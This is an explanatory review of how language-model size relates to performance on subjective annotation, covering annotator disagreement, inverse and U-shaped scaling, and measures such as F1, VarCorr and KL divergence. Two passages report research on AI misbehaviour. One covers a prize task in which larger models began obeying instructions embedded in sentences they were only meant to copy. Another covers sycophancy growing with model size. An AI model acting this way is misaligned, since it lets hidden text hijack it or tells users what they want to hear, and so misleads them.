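# Inverse scaling and other size effects when language models label subjective text

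## What is a subjective annotation task, and what does model size mean?

Annotation is the work of attaching labels to texts: a person, the annotator, reads a post and records whether it is hateful, say, or which emotion it carries. Take a tweet that reads "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, asked five American crowd-workers whether it was offensive, a question close to whether it is hateful. Three answered no and two answered yes. (Before printing the tweet they changed its wording slightly, so that nobody could look up the original.)

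Labelling is subjective when competent people can reasonably give different labels to the same item. Most annotators labelled this tweet "not offensive", so that is its majority label. Its label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label, is 60 percent "not offensive" and 40 percent "offensive". Most datasets keep only the majority label, so a tweet that split annotators three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed.

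Language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, now do much of this annotation work in place of people. It is less certain than people usually assume that larger models do it better, partly because "larger" and "better" can each mean several things.

### Disagreement and error

Annotators often disagree when they label abusive language. They were unanimous on about 43 percent of the 10,753 tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, split four to one on 29 percent and split three to two on 28 percent. These figures probably overstate how often annotators would disagree about tweets in general, because the team deliberately favoured tweets on which five automatic classifiers had differed. In HateXplain, three annotators labelled each of some 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority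 Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of its training posts.

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a linguist assigned a main cause to the disagreement over 1,518 of the three-to-two tweets and judged only 2 to be the result of sloppy work. The linguist attributed 996 to subjectivity, meaning the annotators' own beliefs and sensitivities. For example, a swear word in a complaint about the pandemic offends some readers and not others. Another 302 were ambiguous in their wording, for instance through sarcasm or metaphor, and 218 lacked information, such as whom "them" referred to.

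That last number is uncertain because the linguist inferred the causes from the texts, without knowing who the annotators were. A second linguist repeated the exercise on 200 tweets and agreed only moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The original collectors had also discarded the work of anyone who scored below 70 percent on test tweets with an agreed answer, so most of the careless work was gone before the linguist started. Carelessness may account for more of the disagreement in data about chatbot answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30 percent of examples contain disagreement, and pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases.

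HateXplain allows a different check, because its annotators also highlighted the words behind their choice of label. Muhumuza and colleagues took posts on which the labels split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and compared the highlights of annotators who had chosen different labels. For each pair, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. The result was above one half for 58.2 percent of pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Annotators who had misread the post would be unlikely to highlight the same words, so the split seems to reflect disagreement over where hate speech begins. But with three annotators, one mistake is enough to produce a two-to-one split, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. A three-to-two split is stronger evidence of real disagreement, because it would take two mistakes on the same item.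 *VariErr NLI* (2024) presents a dataset that uses annotators' explanations to separate error from legitimate variation, and describes the boundary between the two as still little understood.

### Three different jobs

Published work often runs together three things that a model might do.

The simplest job is to label the item. For the Fox News tweet, the model should return "not offensive" if it is scored against the majority label. A second job is to predict how a group of people would label the item, and the right answer for this tweet is that 40 percent would call it offensive. A model can be excellent at the first job and useless at the second. For example, a model that always predicts unanimous agreement with the majority label would get every majority label right but never identify the items people disagree about.

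Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, used separate prompts to predict the majority label and the split among annotators. They asked the model which label most annotators would choose, and separately what percentage would choose it. Asking for the label ten times and counting the answers usually predicted the majority label better. Asking for the percentage predicted the split better in over 90 percent of their comparisons.

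The third job is to answer a survey as a given group would. For example, the question might be whether the government should spend more on defence, and the target might be the distribution of answers among voters over 65. Survey respondents report their own opinions, whereas annotators apply set guidelines to text that someone else wrote. Model size could plausibly help with one of these jobs and do little for another, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

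### Parameters, compute and capability

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts gradually so that the model predicts text better. Strictly speaking, a model's size is its parameter count. An "8B" model has eight billion parameters. "Scale" is a looser term that covers size, training data and training compute together.

Researchers usually compare model sizes on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances. Ni and colleagues tested models of 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters. The first four would fall in the lowest tenth of the range on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the step from 8 to 70 billion (a factor of 8.8) takes up nearly as much space as the step from 70 to 671 billion (a factor of 9.6).

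*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) summarises work on scaling laws, which found that a model's average error in predicting text falls as a power law in the parameter count. The formula is L = aN^(−b), where L is the error, N is the parameter count, and a and b are positive constants. Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b), whether the model grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 300 to 600 billion. Adding a billion parameters thus reduces the error of a small model far more than that of a large one.

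Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It rises with both the parameter count and the amount of training text, so a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. For example, DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has 70 billion, but Gopher took 546 zettaFLOPs to train and Chinchilla took 563, according to Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 operations). McKenzie and colleagues use "larger" to mean "trained with more compute" because compute tracks performance more closely than parameter count does, but they warn that comparisons between different model families can still mislead.

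Neither number directly measures general capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, a result the report attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. A newer small model may therefore beat an older large one, so comparing models from different generations mixes the effect of release date with that of size.

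### Total and active parameters

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process every token (a word or a piece of one). A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small trained router sends each token to only a few of them. The size of such a model can therefore be given as its total parameter count or its active parameter count, which is the number of parameters used for any one token.

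The 671-billion-parameter models in the comparison by Ni and colleagues are of this kind. In one of them, DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025), and some shared experts process every token. That leaves 37 billion parameters active, about an eighteenth of the total. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many total parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model next to it in the series but only about half as many active ones, so ranking the models by active parameters changes their order.

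The gap is wider in some recent open models. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 and a dense model from Meta with three others. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two of them. The third is the newest model from the French company Mistral, and its parameter counts come from *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
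|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 | 405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 |

The last two are the same size by one count but differ by 60 percent by the other. It is unclear which count a study of size should use. Roughly, the total limits how much a model can store, and the active count sets how much computation goes into each token. Performance doesn't closely follow either count. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beats Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with one-eleventh as many active parameters. The effect of size also varies with the task. DeepSeek-AI found that V4-Flash trails V4-Pro on tests of knowledge and attributes this to its smaller size, but found that it comes close on reasoning tasks when given longer to work through them.

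### Shapes of a scaling curve

A plot of score against model size can take several shapes. Under positive scaling, performance rises as models get larger. Under inverse scaling, it falls. The other two shapes are non-monotonic, meaning they change direction. A U-shaped curve falls and then rises, while an inverted-U curve rises and then falls. The percentages below are invented.

| Shape | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 billion |
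|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 51 | 62 | 70 | 77 |
| Inverse | 70 | 61 | 55 | 49 |
| U-shaped | 70 | 60 | 63 | 76 |
| Inverted-U | 51 | 63 | 66 | 54 |

Someone who had tested only the two smaller models could not tell the U-shaped row from the inverse one, or the inverted-U row from the positive one. When Wei and colleagues tested a bigger model on a set of tasks known for inverse scaling, several of the curves turned upward. In the table, a higher score is better. But some measures of disagreement use the distance between a model's prediction and the human answer, so a falling line is an improvement.

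An average score can hide how performance changes with model size. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily. For a while the two trends cancelled out and the overall score stayed flat. Something similar could happen in annotation if larger models did better on posts that everyone reads the same way but worse on disputed ones.

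### Training stages and prompts

Two models with the same number of parameters can behave quite differently, depending on their training and the prompt. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training is any later training, mainly to make the model follow instructions, and two forms of it matter for annotation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers with a high predicted rating. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model for correctly solving problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Models trained this way usually write out long reasoning before they answer. Rewarding one correct answer is in clear tension with annotation tasks that have no single correct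 answer, but whether this does any harm has to be tested.

Prompts also vary. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples before the real item, such as five posts with the share of annotators who called each one hateful, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. A fair test of size holds all of this constant. It also helps to know which kind of model produced a result. Most of the models McKenzie and colleagues tested were base models, while Ni and colleagues prompted only post-trained models, the kind people use as annotators.

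### Which models have a known size

The developers of the strongest current models mostly do not publish parameter counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld them for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, which includes size. Mistral has since stated a parameter count for Large 4 and, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, released the weights.

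Outsiders can estimate a closed model's training compute from its developer's hardware and how long it ran, but compute is a poor guide to size, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. Evidence on size therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI suspects that models have kept growing without their sizes being disclosed. If so, the largest models in use are bigger than any that independent researchers can include in a study of size.

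## Where has inverse scaling been found, and did it last?

Most evidence of inverse scaling comes from tasks with a right answer, and much of it from a single contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and others offered up to $250,000 for datasets that showed inverse scaling. They received 99 entries and gave awards to 11. Within months, tests on a larger model showed the trend reversing on several of the winning tasks.

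### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Entrants supplied at least 300 examples, an argument that the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. McKenzie and colleagues then tested the entries on other model series, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one series. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations.

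The judges awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prizes, partly because many entries did not show that the failure would matter in the real world. Entrants designed all 99 entries to make large models fail, so the winners prove that inverse scaling exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

The organisers also gave a sample from each winning task to crowd-workers, who agreed with the official answers 98 to 100 percent of the time. Without this check, inverse scaling would be easy to fake, because better models will score worse on a quiz if "true" and "false" are swapped in its answer key. Subjective annotation has no equivalent way to check its labels.

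McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes.

| Proposed cause | What larger models do | Winning tasks | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Follow memorised text over the prompt | 4 | Completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when the instruction was to end on "heavy" |
| Unwanted imitation | Copy human mistakes in the training data | 1 | Rejecting a valid argument: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet |
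| Distractor task | Perform an easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | Choosing "dog" over "pigeon" when asked what a beagle is not |
| Spurious few-shot | Pick up an accidental pattern in the solved examples | 2 | Hindsight neglect, described below |

These causes are hypotheses that the team inferred from the tasks and the curves, and some tasks are flawed. In the task about valid arguments, for instance, the correct answer is always "yes", so a model with a slight bias towards "no" can score close to zero without any faulty logic.

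In the hindsight-neglect task, the prompt contains ten solved examples about bets. In one, Michael has a 91 percent chance of losing $900 and a 9 percent chance of winning $5. He plays and loses. The answer to whether he made the right decision is no, because the bet's expected value (the average result over many plays) is 0.09 × 5 − 0.91 × 900, or −$818.55. In another, David has a 70 percent chance of winning $250 and a 30 percent chance of losing $5. He plays and wins, and the answer is yes because the expected value is +$173.50.

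All ten answers are correct, but the good bets always win and the bad bets always lose, so the examples fit two rules: "a bet is right if its expected value is positive" and "a bet is right if it wins". In the final question, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, an expected value of −$46.70, and he happens to win. The right answer is no, but a model that has learned the second rule will answer yes.

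The smallest models scored about 50 percent, as if guessing. Accuracy fell below chance at around 10^22 operations of training compute, which suggests that these models had become capable enough to find the wrong rule. Annotation prompts with solved examples carry the same risk. If every hateful example contains a slur, a model may label posts by whether they contain slurs.

### The reversal on larger models

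Wei and colleagues ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, scaling was U-shaped, meaning performance fell and then rose as model size increased. On the remaining task, a set of repetitive algebra questions, performance improved steadily with size.

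A U-shaped curve can show only a partial recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on four of the six tasks, including the beagle questions and the altered quotations, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. They describe the upturn as strong on only two, hindsight neglect and a task about rounding numbers. Each curve also has only four points, so a single model can create the upturn. Wei and colleagues added the 1-billion-parameter model, which sets the starting level, to the original PaLM models. It was trained on only 40 billion tokens.

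GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, also had mixed results. It scored well on hindsight neglect and almost perfectly on the task about valid arguments, but it scored below chance on the altered quotations, and below every GPT-3 model.

Wei and colleagues explain the U shape by supposing that each task contains a distractor task, which models become able to do before the real one. On this account, a small model can't handle the format of the beagle question and picks "dog" or "pigeon" more or less at random. A medium-sized model can do the distractor task, which is to identify a beagle as a dog, but it doesn't account for the "not", so it consistently gives the wrong answer and scores below chance. A large model accounts for the "not" and answers "pigeon".

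The explanation is plausible, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it. It is also hard to refute because nobody can predict how large a model must be for performance to recover. If a curve keeps falling, one can always say that the models are still too small. Some reversals go from better to worse. One winning task told models to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Performance first improved as models learned to copy the pattern, then got worse as they began to follow those instructions.

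Prompting made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four remaining inverse curves became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance rose with size on three of those four tasks and on the beagle questions. They left out the fourth, the task with hidden instructions, because of how it is scored. But McKenzie and colleagues found that examples hurt every model they tested on the rounding task. An inverse curve can therefore change direction when either the models or the kind of prompt changes.

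### Getting worse during training

Performance can also fall while a single model trains. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) used Pythia, a series of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens and saved copies of each during training. This makes comparisons between sizes cleaner than most, because differences in training data cannot explain the results.

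They tested each model at eight points in training, on ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On five of the twelve tasks, performance clearly fell as training went on, and it fell faster in larger models. On three more, there were signs of a fall in only the largest one or two models. One of these three tasks is to copy a sentence exactly, including an error it contains. The 12-billion-parameter model was among the best at this until its performance dropped late in training.

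Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks already known for inverse scaling, so their results can't show how often training does this kind of damage. Surprisingly, larger models did significantly worse on only five of the twelve tasks in their regressions, which cover all the training stages together. Performance had no significant relation to size on six tasks, and larger models did better on the sentence-copying task. Pythia may be too small to show some of the effects. The four proposed causes didn't help predict which tasks would show a decline.

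### Misconceptions, bias and sycophancy

A few older results come from tasks closer to human judgement. On TruthfulQA, larger models were at first less likely to give the true answer, apparently because they had learned popular misconceptions better. That trend did not last. Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the tasks with U-shaped curves, and McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reversed the decline. Larger models also relied more on stereotypes about gender, race and religion when a question didn't contain enough information to answer. Later work reversed this trend too, by having models write text to counter their biases before answering.

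Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, has been more persistent. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of an invented user that revealed the user's views, then asked a question on a topic such as politics or philosophy. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer, and RLHF did not remove the effect. The same work found that RLHF pushed models towards liberal answers to political questions, and this bias grew with size. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that sycophancy kept growing in PaLM models up to 540 billion parameters, with no upturn in performance like those on the prize tasks. They reduced it with a small amount of extra training on artificial examples.

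An annotation prompt should therefore not reveal which label the researcher expects. But agreeing with a user is different from misjudging what annotators think, so larger models are not necessarily worse annotators just because they are more sycophantic.

### Losing on some items while winning on average

A larger model can be more accurate on average than a smaller one and still be reliably worse on particular items. In 2021 Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues looked for such items using BERT, an older type of language model, on three tasks, including judging whether film reviews were positive. Retraining a model from a different random start can change its answer to an item, so they trained many copies of each size. After allowing for this noise, they found that the large version was worse than the "mini" version on at least 1 to 4 percent of items, although its overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points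 higher.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, made a similar comparison with newer models. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. For each problem, Hakim compared the average accuracy of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) with that of large models (at least 70 billion). The small models led by more than five percentage points on 115 problems, or 7.7 percent, and the large models led on 715.

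Across those 115 problems, Hakim reports a correlation of −0.388 between model size and accuracy, with small models ahead by an average of 28.4 points. But Hakim picked the problems because small models had done better on them, which explains part of the negative correlation.

If model size made no difference, and every model had a 50 percent chance of solving every problem, luck alone would still produce large gaps. With groups about as large as Hakim's, small models would lead by more than five points on about 40 percent of the problems, and their average lead on those problems would be roughly 20 to 25 points. Real models don't solve problems at random, and some of the 115 problems may well be harder for large models, but the size of the gap isn't good evidence for that.

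A fair test would pick the problems using some of the models and then measure the correlation in others. Hakim did not hold back any models or problems for this purpose. There are other reasons for caution:

- The methods section describes 11 large models, but the list of models contains only four with 70 billion parameters or more, all from Meta's Llama family. With four models, one lucky or unlucky answer moves the group's accuracy on a problem by 25 points.
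- The reported p-value for the correlation, 0.0035, would fit about 55 data points. With 31 models it would be about 0.03.

Hakim argues that large models write long responses that lead them away from the right answer. To test this, Hakim reran seven models on the 115 problems and asked for brief responses. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent and the small models' fell by 3.1 points, so the gap between them shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points.

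This is useful evidence that the larger models could solve many of the problems, but weaker evidence that long answers caused the failures. Hakim selected problems that large models got wrong with one particular prompt. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so almost any new wording should help the large models. The same reasoning predicts that the small models would do worse, but their scores fell only slightly, so the large models' gain is probably not all luck. However, Hakim did not try a prompt that changed something other than length, or test the effect of brevity on the other 1,370 problems.

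The new prompts changed more than length. On the multiple-choice problems, the original prompt did not specify an answer format, and Hakim's scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not find a clear choice. The brief prompt asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to score. The reading results are consistent with this explanation, since the original prompt there already asked for only "yes" or "no" and the gap between large and small models did not shrink. Hakim instead attributes this to the reading task's need for longer reasoning. On the mathematics set and one of the science sets, the large models overtook the small ones, but those reversals are based on 13 and 11 problems.

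### Vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, also searched ordinary benchmarks for cases where smaller models beat larger ones, but they used models that answer questions about images. They took 19 models from four families and compared models within each family on question categories such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. For each pair, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. They classed a difference of at least five, in a category with at least 20 questions, as inverse scaling.

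Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases of inverse scaling in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. The larger model was ahead by the same margin in 5,000. Choosing cases by outcome creates the same problem as in Hakim's study, but Saxena and colleagues also report a significance test corrected for all 10,434 comparisons. Only 16 of the 375 cases pass that test, while 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model did better pass it.

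Some of the strongest cases held up when tested further. On the jigsaw puzzles, where a model picks the missing piece of a picture, Qwen3-VL scored 84 percent with 4 billion parameters and 62 percent with 32 billion. Molmo 2, from a different developer, dropped from 79 to 59 percent between 4 and 8 billion. The smaller models kept their lead when the team changed the order of the answer options. But models in one family can differ in their training data and image-processing parts, so parameter count may not be the cause. Cases were also rare when the models differed greatly in size. Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest and largest model in each of the three families with more than two sizes, and the smaller one led by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons.

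The team then repeated all 375 cases with chain-of-thought prompting. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, the larger model led by at least five in 101, and neither led by that much in the remaining 178. Part of this change is again expected because the cases were selected for extreme results. Another part came from the smaller models, which lost accuracy in 251 cases. Inverse scaling persisted most often on tests of visual perception, with over 40 percent of cases persisting on two benchmarks, compared with fewer than 8 percent on the main test of university-level knowledge.

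The emotion category comes close to subjective annotation. Smaller models beat larger ones on it in three of the four families, but by only five or six questions out of 120. Chance alone would produce each of those margins more than one time in ten. The benchmark also accepts only one answer per image, even where people might reasonably see different emotions.

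## How is a model scored when people disagree?

When people give different answers to the same item, a score has to compare the model with all of those answers. Several methods do this, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose six of ten annotators call a post hateful, a share of 0.6. Model A predicts a share of 1.0, and model B predicts 0.5. Model A gets the majority label right, but its share is off by 0.4. Model B's share is off by only 0.1, but it gives no majority label because it predicts a tie. The table adds three more posts. All the figures are invented.

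| Post | Annotators who call it hateful | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 60% |

### Three measures for yes-or-no labels

Ni and colleagues score majority labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that both the majority and the model label hateful, FP the number that only the model does, and FN the number that only the majority does. Model A gets posts 1 and 2 right and makes no mistakes, so its F1 is 4/4, or 1. Model B gets post 2 right but wrongly predicts that most annotators would label post 4 hateful, so its F1 is 2/3, or 0.67. Post 1 doesn't count against model B because Ni and colleagues drop any item on which the people or the model split exactly evenly. If post 1 counted as a miss, model B's F1 would be 0.5.

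VarCorr measures whether a model expects disagreement on the posts where people actually disagree. If a share p of annotators say yes, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p). This is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. VarCorr is the Pearson correlation, across posts, between the variance among people and the variance that the model predicts:

VarCorr = Corr(p(1 − p), p̂(1 − p̂))

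Here p̂ is the model's predicted share. The annotators' variances on the four posts are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0.24. Model A's are 0, 0, 0.09 and 0.09, and their correlation with the annotators' variances (VarCorr) is 0, so Model A's predicted variance does not track where people disagree. Model B's variances are 0.25, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.24, and its VarCorr is 0.999. VarCorr would be undefined for a model that predicted a share of 0 or 1 for every post, because its predicted variance would never change.

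Variance is the same whichever side is ahead. Shares of 20 and 80 percent both give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so model B loses nothing on post 4, where it has the majority backwards. A third model that gets every post backwards and predicts 40, 0, 100 and 60 percent would be wrong on all four shares, by an average of 0.6, but its VarCorr would be a perfect 1. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a model that predicted a quarter of the true variance on every post would get a perfect score.

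DistAlign catches these errors. It is the average gap between the actual and predicted shares over n posts, so lower is better:

DistAlign = (1/n) Σ |p − p̂|

Model A's gaps are 0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. Model B's are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.125. DistAlign has a weakness too, because a model can score well by answering 50 percent each time if every post in a test splits people almost evenly.

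Model A therefore scores better on F1, and model B scores better on VarCorr and DistAlign. If model A were a larger version of model B, the same predictions would show positive scaling on F1 and inverse scaling on the other two measures.

Real models can show the same pattern. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict what share of annotators would find a negative emotion in a post, without solved examples or written reasoning. F1 was 0.517 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.568 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. But the larger model had a lower VarCorr (0.208 against 0.282) and a slightly wider average gap (0.307 against 0.294). A larger model can therefore do better on one measure and worse on another with the same outputs. These were the smallest and largest models in the series, and the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models beat both of them on all three measures, so the figures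 don't show a steady trend.

### Measures for survey answers

Survey questions often have more than two options. One way to compare two distributions over several options is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they match and grows as they differ:

KL(people ‖ model) = Σ h ln(h / m)

The sum runs over the options, where h is the share of people who chose an option and m is the share the model predicts. On post 1, model B's divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. Model A's divergence is infinite because it gave no chance to an answer that four people chose. If it had given that answer a 1 percent chance, its divergence would be about 1.18.

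KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. KL(model ‖ people) is about 0.51 for model A, which is bad but finite, and still about 0.02 for model B. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models with the people's distribution first, which heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to an answer that many people give. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put the model's distribution first when comparing models with US census data. KL figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

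KL also ignores the order of the options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal", where KL treats a model that predicts "a fair amount" as no better than one that predicts "not at all". The paper uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each share of answers moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. On a four-point scale, "a fair amount" is one step from "a great deal" and "not at all" is three. With only two options, the distance equals the gap in DistAlign.

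Survey research offers a comparison similar to the one between models A and B. Suh and colleagues tested an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, which combines several models trained on texts from different communities. It cut the error rate in naming a group's most popular answer from 72.7 to 55.6 percent. But its average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 that would result from giving every option the same probability.

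### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

All these measures need a predicted share, and there are three common ways to get one.

The first method uses token probabilities. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives "yes" 57 percent, "no" 38 percent and all other tokens a combined 5 percent. Dropping the other tokens and rescaling gives 57/95, or 60 percent, for "yes". This takes one query, but it works only if the developer makes the probabilities available.

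Repeated sampling works with any model. The researcher asks for a label many times and counts the answers. Ni and colleagues took ten samples, which give a rough estimate. If the true probability of "yes" is 60 percent, the standard error is about 15 points. The estimate also depends on the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. Ni and colleagues sampled their ordinary models at 0.7. For a one-token answer, this would turn a 60 percent probability into 64 percent, and 90 percent into 96.

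The third way is to ask the model for the percentage directly, which gives a verbalised distribution. This did better than sampling in the tests by Ni and colleagues, perhaps partly because their sampling prompt asked for the label that most annotators would choose. Given that prompt, a perfect model would answer "hateful" all ten times on post 1, so the count would be 100 percent, the same as model A's prediction.

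*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared stated percentages with two kinds of repeated query on three surveys, which covered science and health, US public opinion, and values around the world. Its score is based on the Wasserstein distance, with 100 as a perfect match. Averaged over the five models in the main results, stated percentages scored 80.1, asking the same question five times scored 64.0, and asking five differently worded versions scored 64.1. However, for one of the five models, OLMo-2-7B, repeated sampling did better on two of the three surveys.

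### What a model answers and what it states

A stated percentage can contradict the model's own answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking three open models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, to answer World Values Survey questions as people from each of 66 countries and regions would. The paper calls the token probabilities a model's behaviour, because they determine what it will answer, and the stated percentages its knowledge of a group.

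The most likely answer according to the stated percentages differed from the one according to the token probabilities on 37 percent of questions, on average. The stated percentages were closer to the real distributions, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88 (1 is a perfect match) against 0.77 to 0.80 for token probabilities. But the two methods were about equally good at picking the most popular answer, so the advantage lay in how the stated percentages spread probability across the options. Liu and colleagues measured this spread by entropy, scaled from 0 (all the probability on one option) to 1 (an even spread). People's answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were a little too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

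The 37 percent figure probably overstates the contradiction. One prompt called for a single answer from a typical respondent and the other for the distribution of answers across the whole group, so a model could reasonably respond differently. Also, when the distribution a model gives is nearly even, a difference of a point or two decides which answer comes first.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the model's stated distribution with its token probabilities, giving the token probabilities just enough weight that the mixture's most likely answer matches the model's own. Suppose a model states that 55 percent of annotators would call post 1 hateful, but gives "hateful" a probability of only 10 percent when it answers. With a weight of 0.2 on the token probabilities, the mixture is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 55, or 46 percent. Its most likely answer is now "not hateful", the same as the model's, but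 46 percent is further from the true 60 percent than the stated 55 percent was.

Across six models and three sets of survey questions, mixing raised agreement with the model's own answers from 71.6 to 95.6 percent. The average distance from people's answers, measured as the share of misplaced probability, also grew, from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. That increase may be acceptable to someone who wants to describe how a model will behave, but it makes mixing worse for someone who only wants to estimate what people think.

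### Matching individuals and matching the group

Some studies have a model predict each person's answer from a profile, then add up the predictions. Accuracy on individuals is different from accuracy on the total. On post 1, a model that predicts "hateful" for all ten annotators is right about six of them but puts the "hateful" share at 100 percent instead of 60. Another model might predict the correct split of six "hateful" and four "not hateful" but assign the labels to the wrong people, and so be right about as few as two of the ten.

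*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested whether a new prompt can improve one and harm the other. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predicted how 340 Americans had answered two questions in a 2022 survey, about whether vaccines are safe and how much confidence they had in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification. The six prompts differed in where the party appeared and whether the wording was casual or in the style of a formal survey record. Huang and Lee ran each prompt ten times and kept the most common answer.

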